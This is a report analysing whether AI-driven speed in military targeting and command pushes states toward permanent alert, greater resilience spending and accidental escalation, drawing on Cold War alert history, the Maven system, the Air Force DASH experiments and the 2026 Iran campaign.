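# Permanent Military Alert in the Age of Fast AI: Effects on Resilience Spending and Crisis Stability

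## What do alert, decision time and crisis stability mean, and how could AI affect them?

Permanent military alert is the practice of keeping some forces, sensors and staff ready to act at all times. It is largely a product of the nuclear age. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed the Distant Early Warning Line, fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic that watched for Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the new radars could not detect it. As Cortino and Murphy (2026) recount in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the US Air Force responded with missile-warning radars, completed by 1961, and warning satellites in the 1970s.

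Artificial intelligence matters to this history as a source of speed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian body that promotes respect for the laws of war. Its *Frequently asked questions* counts weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis among the military uses of AI. Such software can sift images and signals faster than a human staff, and it can let an attacker move through a computer network faster than a person can review each step. Whether this speed makes the world more dangerous depends on how it affects a few quantities and conditions that people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

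### Alert, decision time and verification time

Alert is a state in which forces or staff stand ready to act within a set, short time. Fighter pilots on Quick Reaction Alert, for example, are on call every hour of the year and in the air less than fifteen minutes after the alarm sounds (NATO, 2021). During 2026 NATO merged this air policing into a wider air defence posture that also covers drones and cruise missiles, but kept the alert aircraft.

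Acton (2013) notes in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that states generally keep substantial portions of their nuclear forces off alert from day to day. They can raise the alert level within hours or days, for instance by dispersing bombers and mobile missiles or fitting warheads to missiles. Dispersal makes the forces harder to destroy, but it can also look to the other side like preparation for an attack and raise the chance of an unauthorised launch. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed aircraft from them, because two Soviet missile submarines had come close to the East Coast. Unlike that alert, a permanent one is not tied to a particular event whose passing would end it.

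Nuclear forces at the high end of alert can launch within minutes. This readiness allows launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before it lands. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives Russia and the United States as examples; China's version is called early warning counterstrike.

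Decision time is the time between a decision-maker receiving a warning and having to choose. If a ship's captain learns of an incoming missile two minutes before impact, and the ship's defences need thirty seconds to fire, the captain has ninety seconds to decide. Verification time is the time needed to find out whether a warning is true. When a satellite detects the heat of a rocket launch, verification time is how long US officers wait for confirmation from ground radars that track the missile in mid-flight.

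The relation between decision time and verification time matters more than either alone. Let *D* be the decision time and *V* the verification time remaining when the warning arrives. If *V* is longer than *D*, the decision-maker has to choose before verification is complete, however calm and well advised he or she is. AI could shorten *V* by processing sensor data faster, but it could also shorten *D* by helping an opponent act faster.

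### Crisis stability, escalation and resilience

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other will. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Strategy of Conflict* (1960) described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may consider striking only because it expects the other to, and each side's preparations confirm the other's expectation. Soviet planning in the 1960s illustrates this instability. According to Acton, it relied exclusively on pre-empting an American attack, in part because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to pre-empt too.

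The usual remedy is a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could answer it, such as missiles on submarines at sea. If both sides have one, neither can disarm the other, and most of the advantage of striking first disappears. Acton calls this technical side first-strike stability. He treats it as necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, since leaders can also err because of emotion, bad advice or misperception. Critics have long objected that wars have political causes and that the properties of weapons explain little. Acton accepts the premise, but the theory of crisis stability only concerns what happens once relations are already close to breaking, when fear that the other side will strike first could break them. Claims about AI and crisis stability should likewise be read as claims about added pressure toward war when relations are already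 bad.

Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues for the US Air Force, defines it as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Combatants often cross such a threshold on purpose. In *inadvertent escalation*, a combatant acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. In 1950 UN forces advanced into North Korea after their leaders dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war, which it then did. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Chinese border had provoked Beijing, but Chinese records suggest that the threshold was further south, at the 38th parallel. *Accidental escalation* starts with a malfunction, an error or an act that no one in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German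 bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

The London case shows that an accident may only begin an escalation, which deliberate choices then continue. If a leader orders retaliation because of a false alarm, the order is deliberate, but the escalation is accidental because a malfunction started it. The distinction also matters in practice because different types of escalation need different remedies. Threats do not prevent inadvertent escalation, since the opponent does not realise that there is a choice to make, but clearer thresholds may help. To prevent accidents, armed forces rely on training, reliable equipment and strict rules. These remedies can conflict, and RAND notes that steps to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely. Keeping forces on alert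 is probably one such step.

Resilience is the ability to keep working through an attack and recover quickly from it. NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* (2024) applies the word to whole societies, including their capacity to absorb natural disasters and infrastructure failures. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future concepts, defines it more narrowly as the ability of military forces to withstand, respond and recover. For example, the United States maintains airborne command posts so that a president could still reach the nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the Pentagon's command centre.

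### The stages of a military decision

A military decision has four stages: sense, interpret, choose and act. For example, when a headquarters is hunting a mobile missile launcher, drones and satellites collect images (sense). Analysts identify the launcher in the images and work out where it is heading (interpret). The staff offer the commander several plans, called *courses of action*, and the commander picks one or decides to wait (choose). If the commander orders a strike, a unit fires a weapon and someone checks whether it hit (act). "Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

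AI speeds up these stages unevenly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe current uses as concentrated in interpretation. Software filters and flags intelligence, compares a person's pattern of life with those of known suspects, and draws up and ranks lists of targets. In sensing, AI mostly helps by monitoring data that is already being collected; one reported Israeli system alerts its operators when a chosen person's mobile phone arrives at a given place. For choosing, developers offer language models that help plan an attack or select a munition, but Blanchard and Bruun judge that meaningful AI support for setting a campaign's overall goals is still largely an aspiration. In acting, AI can track a target, indicate which weapon is available and help assess the damage, but it does not shorten the flight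 of a missile already in the air.

Most of these uses involve decision-support systems, which gather data, assess a situation or propose actions while a person makes the decision. One example is the Maven Smart System, used in US and NATO headquarters. SIPRI divides the functions of these systems into describing a situation, predicting what may follow and prescribing a response. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

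Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how their mistakes cause harm. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on how well the person checks the output, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens it. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. The ICRC observes that air-defence systems can count as autonomous weapons, though they generally run on simple rules. The American Patriot missile system can change category with a setting: in manual mode an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has selected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it by itself.

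### Imposed and chosen time pressure

Time pressure can be imposed from outside, for example by a missile's flight time, or chosen, when one side wants to act faster than its opponent. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) make much the same distinction between "inherent" and "induced" scarcity of time in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*.

The standard example of an imposed time limit is a nuclear attack on the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for the US Congress, a missile from Russian territory would arrive in around thirty minutes and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. The president gets only part of this time. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group campaigning for nuclear disarmament, a satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust about one minute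 after launch. Officers must then assess the signal and bring the president and senior advisers together in an emergency conference. Any order to retaliate must go out, and the American missiles must leave their silos, before the warheads land. Analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, puts the time for weighing alternatives at two to three minutes at best.

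The sum behind such estimates is a subtraction:

*D* = *F* − *S* − *L*

Here *F* is the flight time, *S* the time for detecting the attack, assessing it and reaching the president, and *L* the time for transmitting the order and launching. If *F* is 30 minutes and the decision time *D* is under 10, then *S* and *L* together take more than 20. If they took as long for a submarine missile with a flight time of 15 minutes, *D* would be negative, meaning the warheads would land before there was any time to decide. Officers would cut steps in such a case, and these could include the checks on the warning.

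Even here, the deadline depends on policy as well as the missiles' flight time. The thirty-minute limit applies only if the president wants to fire before the attack destroys land-based missiles or the command system. The Congressional Research Service notes that submarine-based missiles might survive, so the president could decide to delay the response.

When a headquarters speeds up its own targeting, its commanders choose the time pressure they work under. They want to strike before the target moves or the enemy acts, but no warhead is heading towards them. Amoroso and colleagues take their example from Gaza, relying on reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Anonymous military sources told those outlets that AI had raised the output of one Israeli targeting division from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source complained that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated.

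In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers who each work 600 minutes a day have 6,000 minutes between them. They can spend an hour on each target if 100 are proposed a day, but only six minutes if 1,000 are. The commander could relieve this time pressure by hiring more reviewers or accepting a backlog, so the pressure counts as chosen rather than imposed. But when one headquarters chooses to work faster, it imposes pressure on the opposing headquarters, which may decide to speed up in return.

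### Three claims and the chain that connects them

Three claims about AI and military speed follow from these ideas. The *alert claim* is that speed leads to permanent alert, because a force that needs hours to get ready is of little use against an attack that takes minutes. The *resilience claim* is that speed increases spending on resilience, because a defender who cannot stop a fast attack must be able to survive it. The *accident claim* is that speed raises the risk of accidental escalation, because errors spread further before anyone catches them.

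Set out in order, the reasoning behind them runs as follows.

1. AI shortens particular steps in sensing, interpreting and choosing.
2. The whole path from finding a target to striking it becomes shorter.
3. Opponents notice, and fear that an attack could disable their forces or their command before they have decided anything.
4. They keep more forces and staff on alert, adopt quicker launch procedures, or pay for forces and networks that can survive the first blow.
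5. With more forces ready and less time to check, a false alarm or a malfunction is more likely to end in an attack.

Each step could hold while the next fails. Speeding up one task may shorten the whole process only slightly. If AI cuts one task from ten minutes to one in a process that takes an hour, the process still takes fifty-one minutes. AI may also add work. Amoroso and colleagues argue that in nuclear warning, where a single false detection could be catastrophic, checking the AI's output may use up the time gained. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, add that leaders may lose time wondering what the adversary's AI is doing.

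How much a state fears a faster opponent depends on what it stands to lose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in a journal roundtable, describes how states that expect to lose at machine speed might turn to launch on warning or to pre-delegation (giving lower commanders advance authority to launch). According to the article, the more a state trusts its second-strike forces to survive, the less reason it has to take such risks. The article also notes that leaders want to keep control over escalation and preserve their own freedom of action, which discourages these steps.

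Fear might also lead to resilience instead of alert. A force that can survive an attack has less need to be ready to launch within minutes, so the resilience claim could be true exactly where the alert claim is false. A force on alert also won't necessarily fire because of an error. A president may wait, an officer may doubt what the screen shows, and AI might cut verification time by more than it cuts decision time. The accident claim would then be false even with every missile on alert.

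It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, because a state could be on permanent alert, spend heavily on resilience and run a real risk of accidental war even if neither side used machine learning. Cortino and Murphy record that fear of a surprise attack led the United States to pay for redundant and dispersed command facilities late in the Cold War. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, makes a similar case for resilience today, arguing that drones, like the intermediate-range missiles of the Cold War, have removed the protection of distance.

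## How much has AI shortened decisions in military command?

AI has cut some tasks in military headquarters from hours or minutes to seconds, and it has helped American forces process more targets with fewer people. There is much less evidence that it has shortened whole decisions, from the first sensor report to the strike, and hardly any about decisions by political leaders.

The question is hard to answer partly because officials use "speed" to mean both *lead time*, the time from detecting a target to striking it, and *throughput*, the number of targets a headquarters handles in a day. Adding a second team can double a headquarters' throughput without shortening its lead time. An opponent has reason to fear both, because a short lead time lets an attacker hit a missile launcher before it drives away, and high throughput lets an attacker destroy many targets on the first day.

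### How Maven turns sensor data into an order

The best-documented system is the US Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. At the time, analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to Congress. The software company Palantir became the project's main industry partner, and its platform now puts intelligence, maps and orders on one screen.

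When a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher, the image enters Maven alongside drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision software picks out the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

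The next step is to weigh the launcher against other targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a Washington Post report, says Maven supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance during the 2026 war with Iran. Maven also has a tool for choosing weapons, which Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. It proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

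Once a person has approved the strike, the software sends the target data and the fire order directly to the artillery unit's computer system, according to *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a Georgetown University study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Drone or satellite images later show whether the strike worked. Large language models, which Anthropic supplied at the start of the Iran war, let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action.

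AI targeting is a chain of separate aids with people between them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the algorithms do not turn raw data into a finished, approved target.

Much of the time saved has little to do with machine judgement. Stanley said in March 2026 that staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that gathering data took 97% of the time, leaving 3% for analysis. If a shared database eliminated nearly all the gathering, the work could be about 33 times faster (1 ÷ 0.03) without any improvement in the analysis. Cukor was speaking loosely in an interview, but his recollection suggests that ordinary data-sharing software accounts for part of the speedup usually credited to AI.

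### What the headline figures measure

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The study concludes that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The corps developed its version of Maven in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise.

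That is a hundredfold reduction in labour at equal performance, so it does not show that any target moved from detection to strike faster. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war two decades apart, and sensors and networks improved in that time for reasons other than AI.

Two further figures, which CSIS takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, do concern speed. In the book, an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The agency produced Maven's computer-vision models, so the official was judging its own work. The official does not say when the timing starts and ends, or whether the two gains combine to make targeting fifty times faster.

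*Defense Command and Control* (2025), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also cites a tenfold gain, but in throughput. CENTCOM told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing tools from a Pentagon experiment.

CSIS likewise says that the more than 1,000 targets struck on the opening day of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), which quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, calling the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If American forces managed about half the scale fourteen years before Project Maven began, the tenfold figure cannot describe the air campaign as a whole. It may still be right for the number of targets that one headquarters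 can process.

Officials made larger claims during and after the war. Cooper said in March 2026 that AI tools could turn processes that took hours, or sometimes days, into seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that Cooper did not identify the systems. In May, Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The seconds presumably refer to single tasks and the hours to coordination between many units. If so, the hours are the better guide to lead time. Stanley made a more modest claim in September, reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them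 in minutes, with targets already marked.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began its attack on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

It would be a mistake to conclude that someone had 86 seconds to judge each target. Teams work in parallel. If *r* is the number of targets that pass through review per hour and *t* is the number of hours each one spends there, then the number under review at any moment is

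*N* = *r* × *t*

A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour. If each target received an hour of review, about 42 reviews would be running at once. That would require many staff, but a large command could plausibly have them. Estimating the time spent on each target therefore requires knowing how many teams were at work as well as the rate of strikes.

Staff had also prepared many of the targets long before the strikes. In Lopez's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026), an official Pentagon account, Caine describes "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets and mentions hundreds of preplanned targets. A reviewer may have spent a day on one of these the previous autumn. Early review is also risky, because a building's use can change before the strike.

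The pace after the first day supports this reading. *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026) reports CENTCOM's count of targets struck in the first three days. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the total after 13 days, with updates on 28 March and 6 April. The daily averages below are calculated from these rounded totals.

| Period | Total targets struck by the end | Average per day in the period |
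|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Days 2 and 3 | over 1,700 | about 350 |
| Days 4 to 13 | about 6,000 | about 430 |
| Days 14 to 29 | over 11,000 | about 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | over 13,000 | about 220 |

The pace of strikes fell after the first day although the software was no slower, probably because the first day had used up a stock of prepared targets and a month's build-up of forces. From then on, the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets probably set the pace. President Trump said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target".

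Faster analysis would not have brought the first bombs of the opening attack forward by much. According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), CENTCOM received the president's final order at 15:38 Washington time on 27 February, and major operations began at 01:15 the next morning. During those nine hours and 37 minutes, crews rehearsed and loaded weapons while two aircraft carriers moved into position. Some of the wait was probably deliberate, because Caine said that the strike depended on a "trigger event" carried out by Israeli forces.

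An article from Georgia Tech (2026) credits the tempo in Iran to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, weighing options and coordinating forces. The article argues that AI can help throughout targeting only because a very large number of people keep the process running. The campaign is good evidence that a force with AI can sustain a high throughput, but it cannot show how much of that throughput was due to AI, because nobody can rerun the campaign without Maven.

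### The DASH experiments

Experiments can compare the speed of decisions made with and without AI, which isn't possible in a war. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in planning speed with no more mistakes than people made.

DASH-2 took place in Las Vegas that summer and tested only the choice of the best available weapon for an already identified target. Developers from six companies and one military team watched crews work without AI and had two weeks to build tools for them. The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, according to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

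Major General Robert Claude told reporters that AI tools wrote ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to write three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that people needed 320 seconds per plan and the tools 0.8, which makes the tools 400 times faster.

Not all of the AI plans would have worked. General Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather, and partly blamed the two-week limit. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the official press release's enthusiasm, which put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both could be right if the staff also wrote unworkable plans, but the release gives no error rate for the staff. It reports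 70% validity for one tool, which a single adjustment would have raised above 90%.

AI tools can also produce solutions faster than people can check them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output.

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with harder problems and American, Canadian and British operators. They had to plan long-range strikes, move aircraft to other bases, and deal with problems in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* for the Air Force. AI tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

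The gap in quality is large, but the conditions favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their comfort zone. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents beforehand, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. Doing that work in a real crisis would take time.

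The comparison also uses the best result among several tools (97%) but a typical result for people. The Air Force observed no hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), but Ohlund said none of the industry tools was ready for operational use. Organisers added the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

The published numbers from both experiments cover only the writing of plans, not how long a commander would need to compare the plans and approve one, or whether the plans would succeed against an enemy who reacts. The Air Force counts generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

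### What a faster step does to the whole process

Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes to get from a sensor report to an order, and spends 16 of them writing the options. If AI made the writing instant, the process would still take 44 minutes, only 27% less.

More generally, let *T* be the total time, *p* the share of it that a task takes up, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that task. The new total is

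*T*′ = *T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. With *p* = 16/60 and the 400-fold gain from DASH-2, the new total is 44.04 minutes. Further improvement in the planning software could save at most another 2.4 seconds.

Checking the plans can take up even the time saved. Suppose the 44 minutes include two minutes for checking each of three plans. If the software produces ten plans, checking them all takes 20 minutes instead of six, and the whole process takes 58. The commander can avoid this by asking for only three plans, but then gives up the wider choice that the Air Force counts among the main benefits.

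Stanley reports a drop from weeks to hours for CENTCOM. Under this law, speeding up only one modest step could not produce a gain that large. The software would have to remove delays across most of the process, including data collection and handovers between units.

### The slower parts of the process

Air strikes, for example, still require a lot of coordination. American forces plan most of them through the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours. The cycle produces an air tasking order, which sets out every mission for one day, including the radio frequencies and the tanker from which each aircraft will refuel.

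In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's account of the cycle, planners spend the first 12 hours turning the commander's guidance into directions for the air forces. In the next 24, they list targets in order of priority. Matching each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and supporting flights takes 30 hours, the first 12 of which overlap with work on the list. Writing and distributing the order takes another six hours, and units then have 12 hours before the day's flying begins.

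The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and an Air Force manual reaffirmed it in 2024. One author saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had to wait three or four days to hit targets that the staff had already identified. An air force can still strike hundreds of targets a day even if each one takes three days to plan, because each order covers one day and planners work on several orders at once.

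Planners lock the main target list 36 hours before the flying starts. If a commander then wants to swap in dozens of other targets, the swaps force further changes to the assignments of aircraft, crews and tankers. Urgent targets can go through a faster process called dynamic targeting, but only a few aircraft stand by for it.

AI could considerably speed up the matching of aircraft to targets. The study compares this task to the way FedEx and Amazon schedule deliveries, and estimates that software could cut it from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. This is a forecast about a system that does not yet exist. The authors think getting access to the data will be harder than developing the software, because information about weapons, crews and aircraft often sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. Classification rules and poor communications also force staff to edit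 separate copies, so a planner with an old copy may not know that a site has been moved to the no-strike list.

GAO found similar obstacles across joint command and control. Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to connect data from all the services under a concept called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, which run American military operations, and found that analysts still copied data by hand from one system into another, that the services were building their own systems largely in isolation, and that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress. Excessive classification also hindered data sharing, and the officials it spoke to knew of nobody working on a solution.

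All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in early 2026. But the audit predates the Iran war, and some of the conditions it describes have changed. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, by Stanley's count, and every combatant command was using it.

### More deliberation or more strikes?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that commanders could use any time AI saves to review decisions more closely or to carry out more strikes. They also warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may cut the people and time available for judgement, and that staff may check less because they assume the system has already checked.

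The Army's stated goals lean towards more strikes. Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, although this includes decisions to reject a target. Officers of the 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and might reach 5,000 with more advanced AI. If a cell of 20 people, each working 12 hours a day, handled 5,000 targets daily, each target would get just under three minutes of one person's time. The corps has not proposed that combination, but it shows that cutting staff and processing more targets both reduce the time people can spend on each one.

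The official statements on Iran give the number of targets struck, but not how long people spent on each one or what share of the proposed targets they rejected. Those two figures would settle the question. Cooper's assurance that "humans will always make final decisions" could be true whether people spent ten seconds or ten hours on a review.

Munitions supplies also limit extra strikes. Stanley said the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. Artillery units face the same problem on a smaller scale, since faster targeting will use up their ammunition sooner unless resupply also speeds up.

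### Other armed forces and political leaders

Published accounts of systems outside the United States describe what the systems do much more often than they report how much time they save. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic decision support, but do not say how much time any of them saves. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, gave the Israeli figures of 50 targets a year and 100 a day in a 2023 interview with the news site Ynet, but these again measure throughput. NATO's use of Maven and some members' participation in a 2023 Scarlet Dragon exercise show adoption, but not that NATO commanders decide faster.

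In Ukraine, some of the clearest gains in speed come after the decision to attack. White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes small attack drones whose onboard AI completes the final approach when jamming is heavy. White also argues that speed is gradually removing the "decide" step, so that commanders will increasingly set conditions in advance and let machines act when they are met. The strongest examples of this are defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which have very little time to fire at incoming weapons, but they do not show that headquarters have stopped deciding whether to attack.

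The evidence is thinnest for political leaders. Stanley told Congress that Maven offers a shared view to everyone from operators in the field up to the president. This might shorten a briefing, but the statement includes no figure for how long presidential decisions took before or after Maven. *Beyond Targeting* leaves decisions at higher levels to a later paper, and the DASH participants were military operators solving tactical problems.

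The Iran war does not show whether AI speeds up decisions when a leader has only minutes to judge a warning of incoming missiles. The president gave the order after a 30-day build-up and failed negotiations, at a time of Washington's choosing. None of the time savings reported for Maven or DASH was measured under a missile warning either.

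## Why would faster opponents keep forces on permanent alert?

A force can rest only while it expects more warning than it needs to get ready. Let *W* be the warning planners expect, from the first sign they would act on to the moment the attack lands, and *P* the time the force needs to prepare. While *W* is longer than *P*, crews can sleep at home and weapons can stay in storage. Once *W* is shorter, the force has to do part of its preparation before the sign appears. Because nobody knows when that will be, the force has to stay partly prepared all the time.

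Suppose a bomber wing needs six hours to recall its crews, load its weapons and take off. If it has 24 hours of warning, or even eight, it can wait for the warning before it starts preparing. If the warning falls to two hours, it must keep weapons loaded and crews on the base day and night. An opponent's speed matters for alert only if it cuts a force's warning time below its preparation time, so the same opponent may force one unit onto permanent alert but not another.

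Warning can be broken down further:

*W* = *B* + *F* − *R*

Here *B* is the time the opponent spends on visible preparations, *F* is the weapons' flight time and *R* is the time the defender takes to recognise what is happening. If the opponent spends 16 hours visibly loading weapons, the flight takes ten hours and the defender needs two hours to recognise what is happening, the defender gets 24 hours of warning. A missile ready in its silo needs no visible preparation and its flight takes thirty minutes, so the defender gets less than thirty minutes of warning.

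AI can affect both *B* and *R*. Software that plans a strike in an hour instead of a day shortens *B* only if the defender could have observed the planning. Ships and tanker aircraft are easier to observe than planning, and they take as long to move as before. The American attack on Iran in February 2026 followed a 30-day build-up, however fast Maven processed the targets. Software that reads satellite images faster shortens *R* and so gives the defender more warning.

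### The cost of a post that is never empty

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one post filled around the clock needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If leave, sickness and training take up a fifth of everyone's time, the number rises to 5.25. A warning centre with ten desks needs about 53 staff, while the same ten desks staffed only in working hours would need 12 or 13.

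AI might let one officer do the work of several, which would reduce the number of posts. But each remaining post would still need more than four people if it had to be staffed 24 hours a day, all week.

A bomber can be kept on alert with slightly fewer crews because they may sleep on duty. In 1961 Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had half its bombers on alert and planned for 1.8 crews per aircraft. That works out to 3.6 crews for each aircraft on alert, so each crew would spend about 47 hours a week on alert, in addition to training.

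### Why American bombers waited at the runway

In its first years, Strategic Air Command (SAC) could respond slowly because its bases were out of Soviet reach. It expected to launch a counterattack within a few days of an enemy's first move. That changed once the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range bombers. SAC's official history of alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991) reprints a memorandum that its commander, General Thomas Power, sent to the crews in November 1957. Power distinguished strategic warning, which gives a commander time to move into fighting position, from tactical warning, which forces the commander to fight from wherever the force is. He expected only tactical warning, with a few hours against bombers and "a mere fraction of an hour" once missiles were operational.

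Ground alert had begun on 1 October 1957, with crews kept near loaded bombers that could take off within 15 minutes. General Power was therefore preparing partly for a missile threat that was still to come. Armed forces today could likewise raise their alert level because of what they expect an opponent's AI to be able to do in five years.

SAC aimed to keep a third of its aircraft on alert. Planners based that share on what training, staffing and supplies would allow, as well as on the threat SAC feared. SAC did not reach that goal until 1960. President Kennedy then raised it to half, and by 1962 SAC required 625 bombers on alert.

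SAC also kept a few armed bombers in the air so that missiles could not destroy them on the ground. In the early 1960s, TIME's *SAC'S DEADLY DAILY DOZEN* put the cost of keeping twelve B-52s airborne at $65 million a year in fuel and spare parts, or more than $5 million per aircraft. General Power wanted at least a quarter of the bombers on airborne alert, which would have added $750 million a year to SAC's $8 billion budget.

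Alert also competed with combat for bombers and crews. Because of the war in Vietnam, SAC could not fill its alert lines, and at the end of 1969 it had only 100 of the 190 bombers it was required to keep on alert.

Missiles eased the burden of alert they had helped create. The Minuteman and Titan II missiles of the 1960s stood in hardened silos, could launch almost immediately and cost much less to operate than bombers. Strategic Air Command reports that over 90% of them were on alert. For such a missile, *P* is only minutes even in calm years, so a government saves little by taking it off alert. This helps explain why missile alert has outlasted the crises and fears that first justified it.

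### Palomares and Thule

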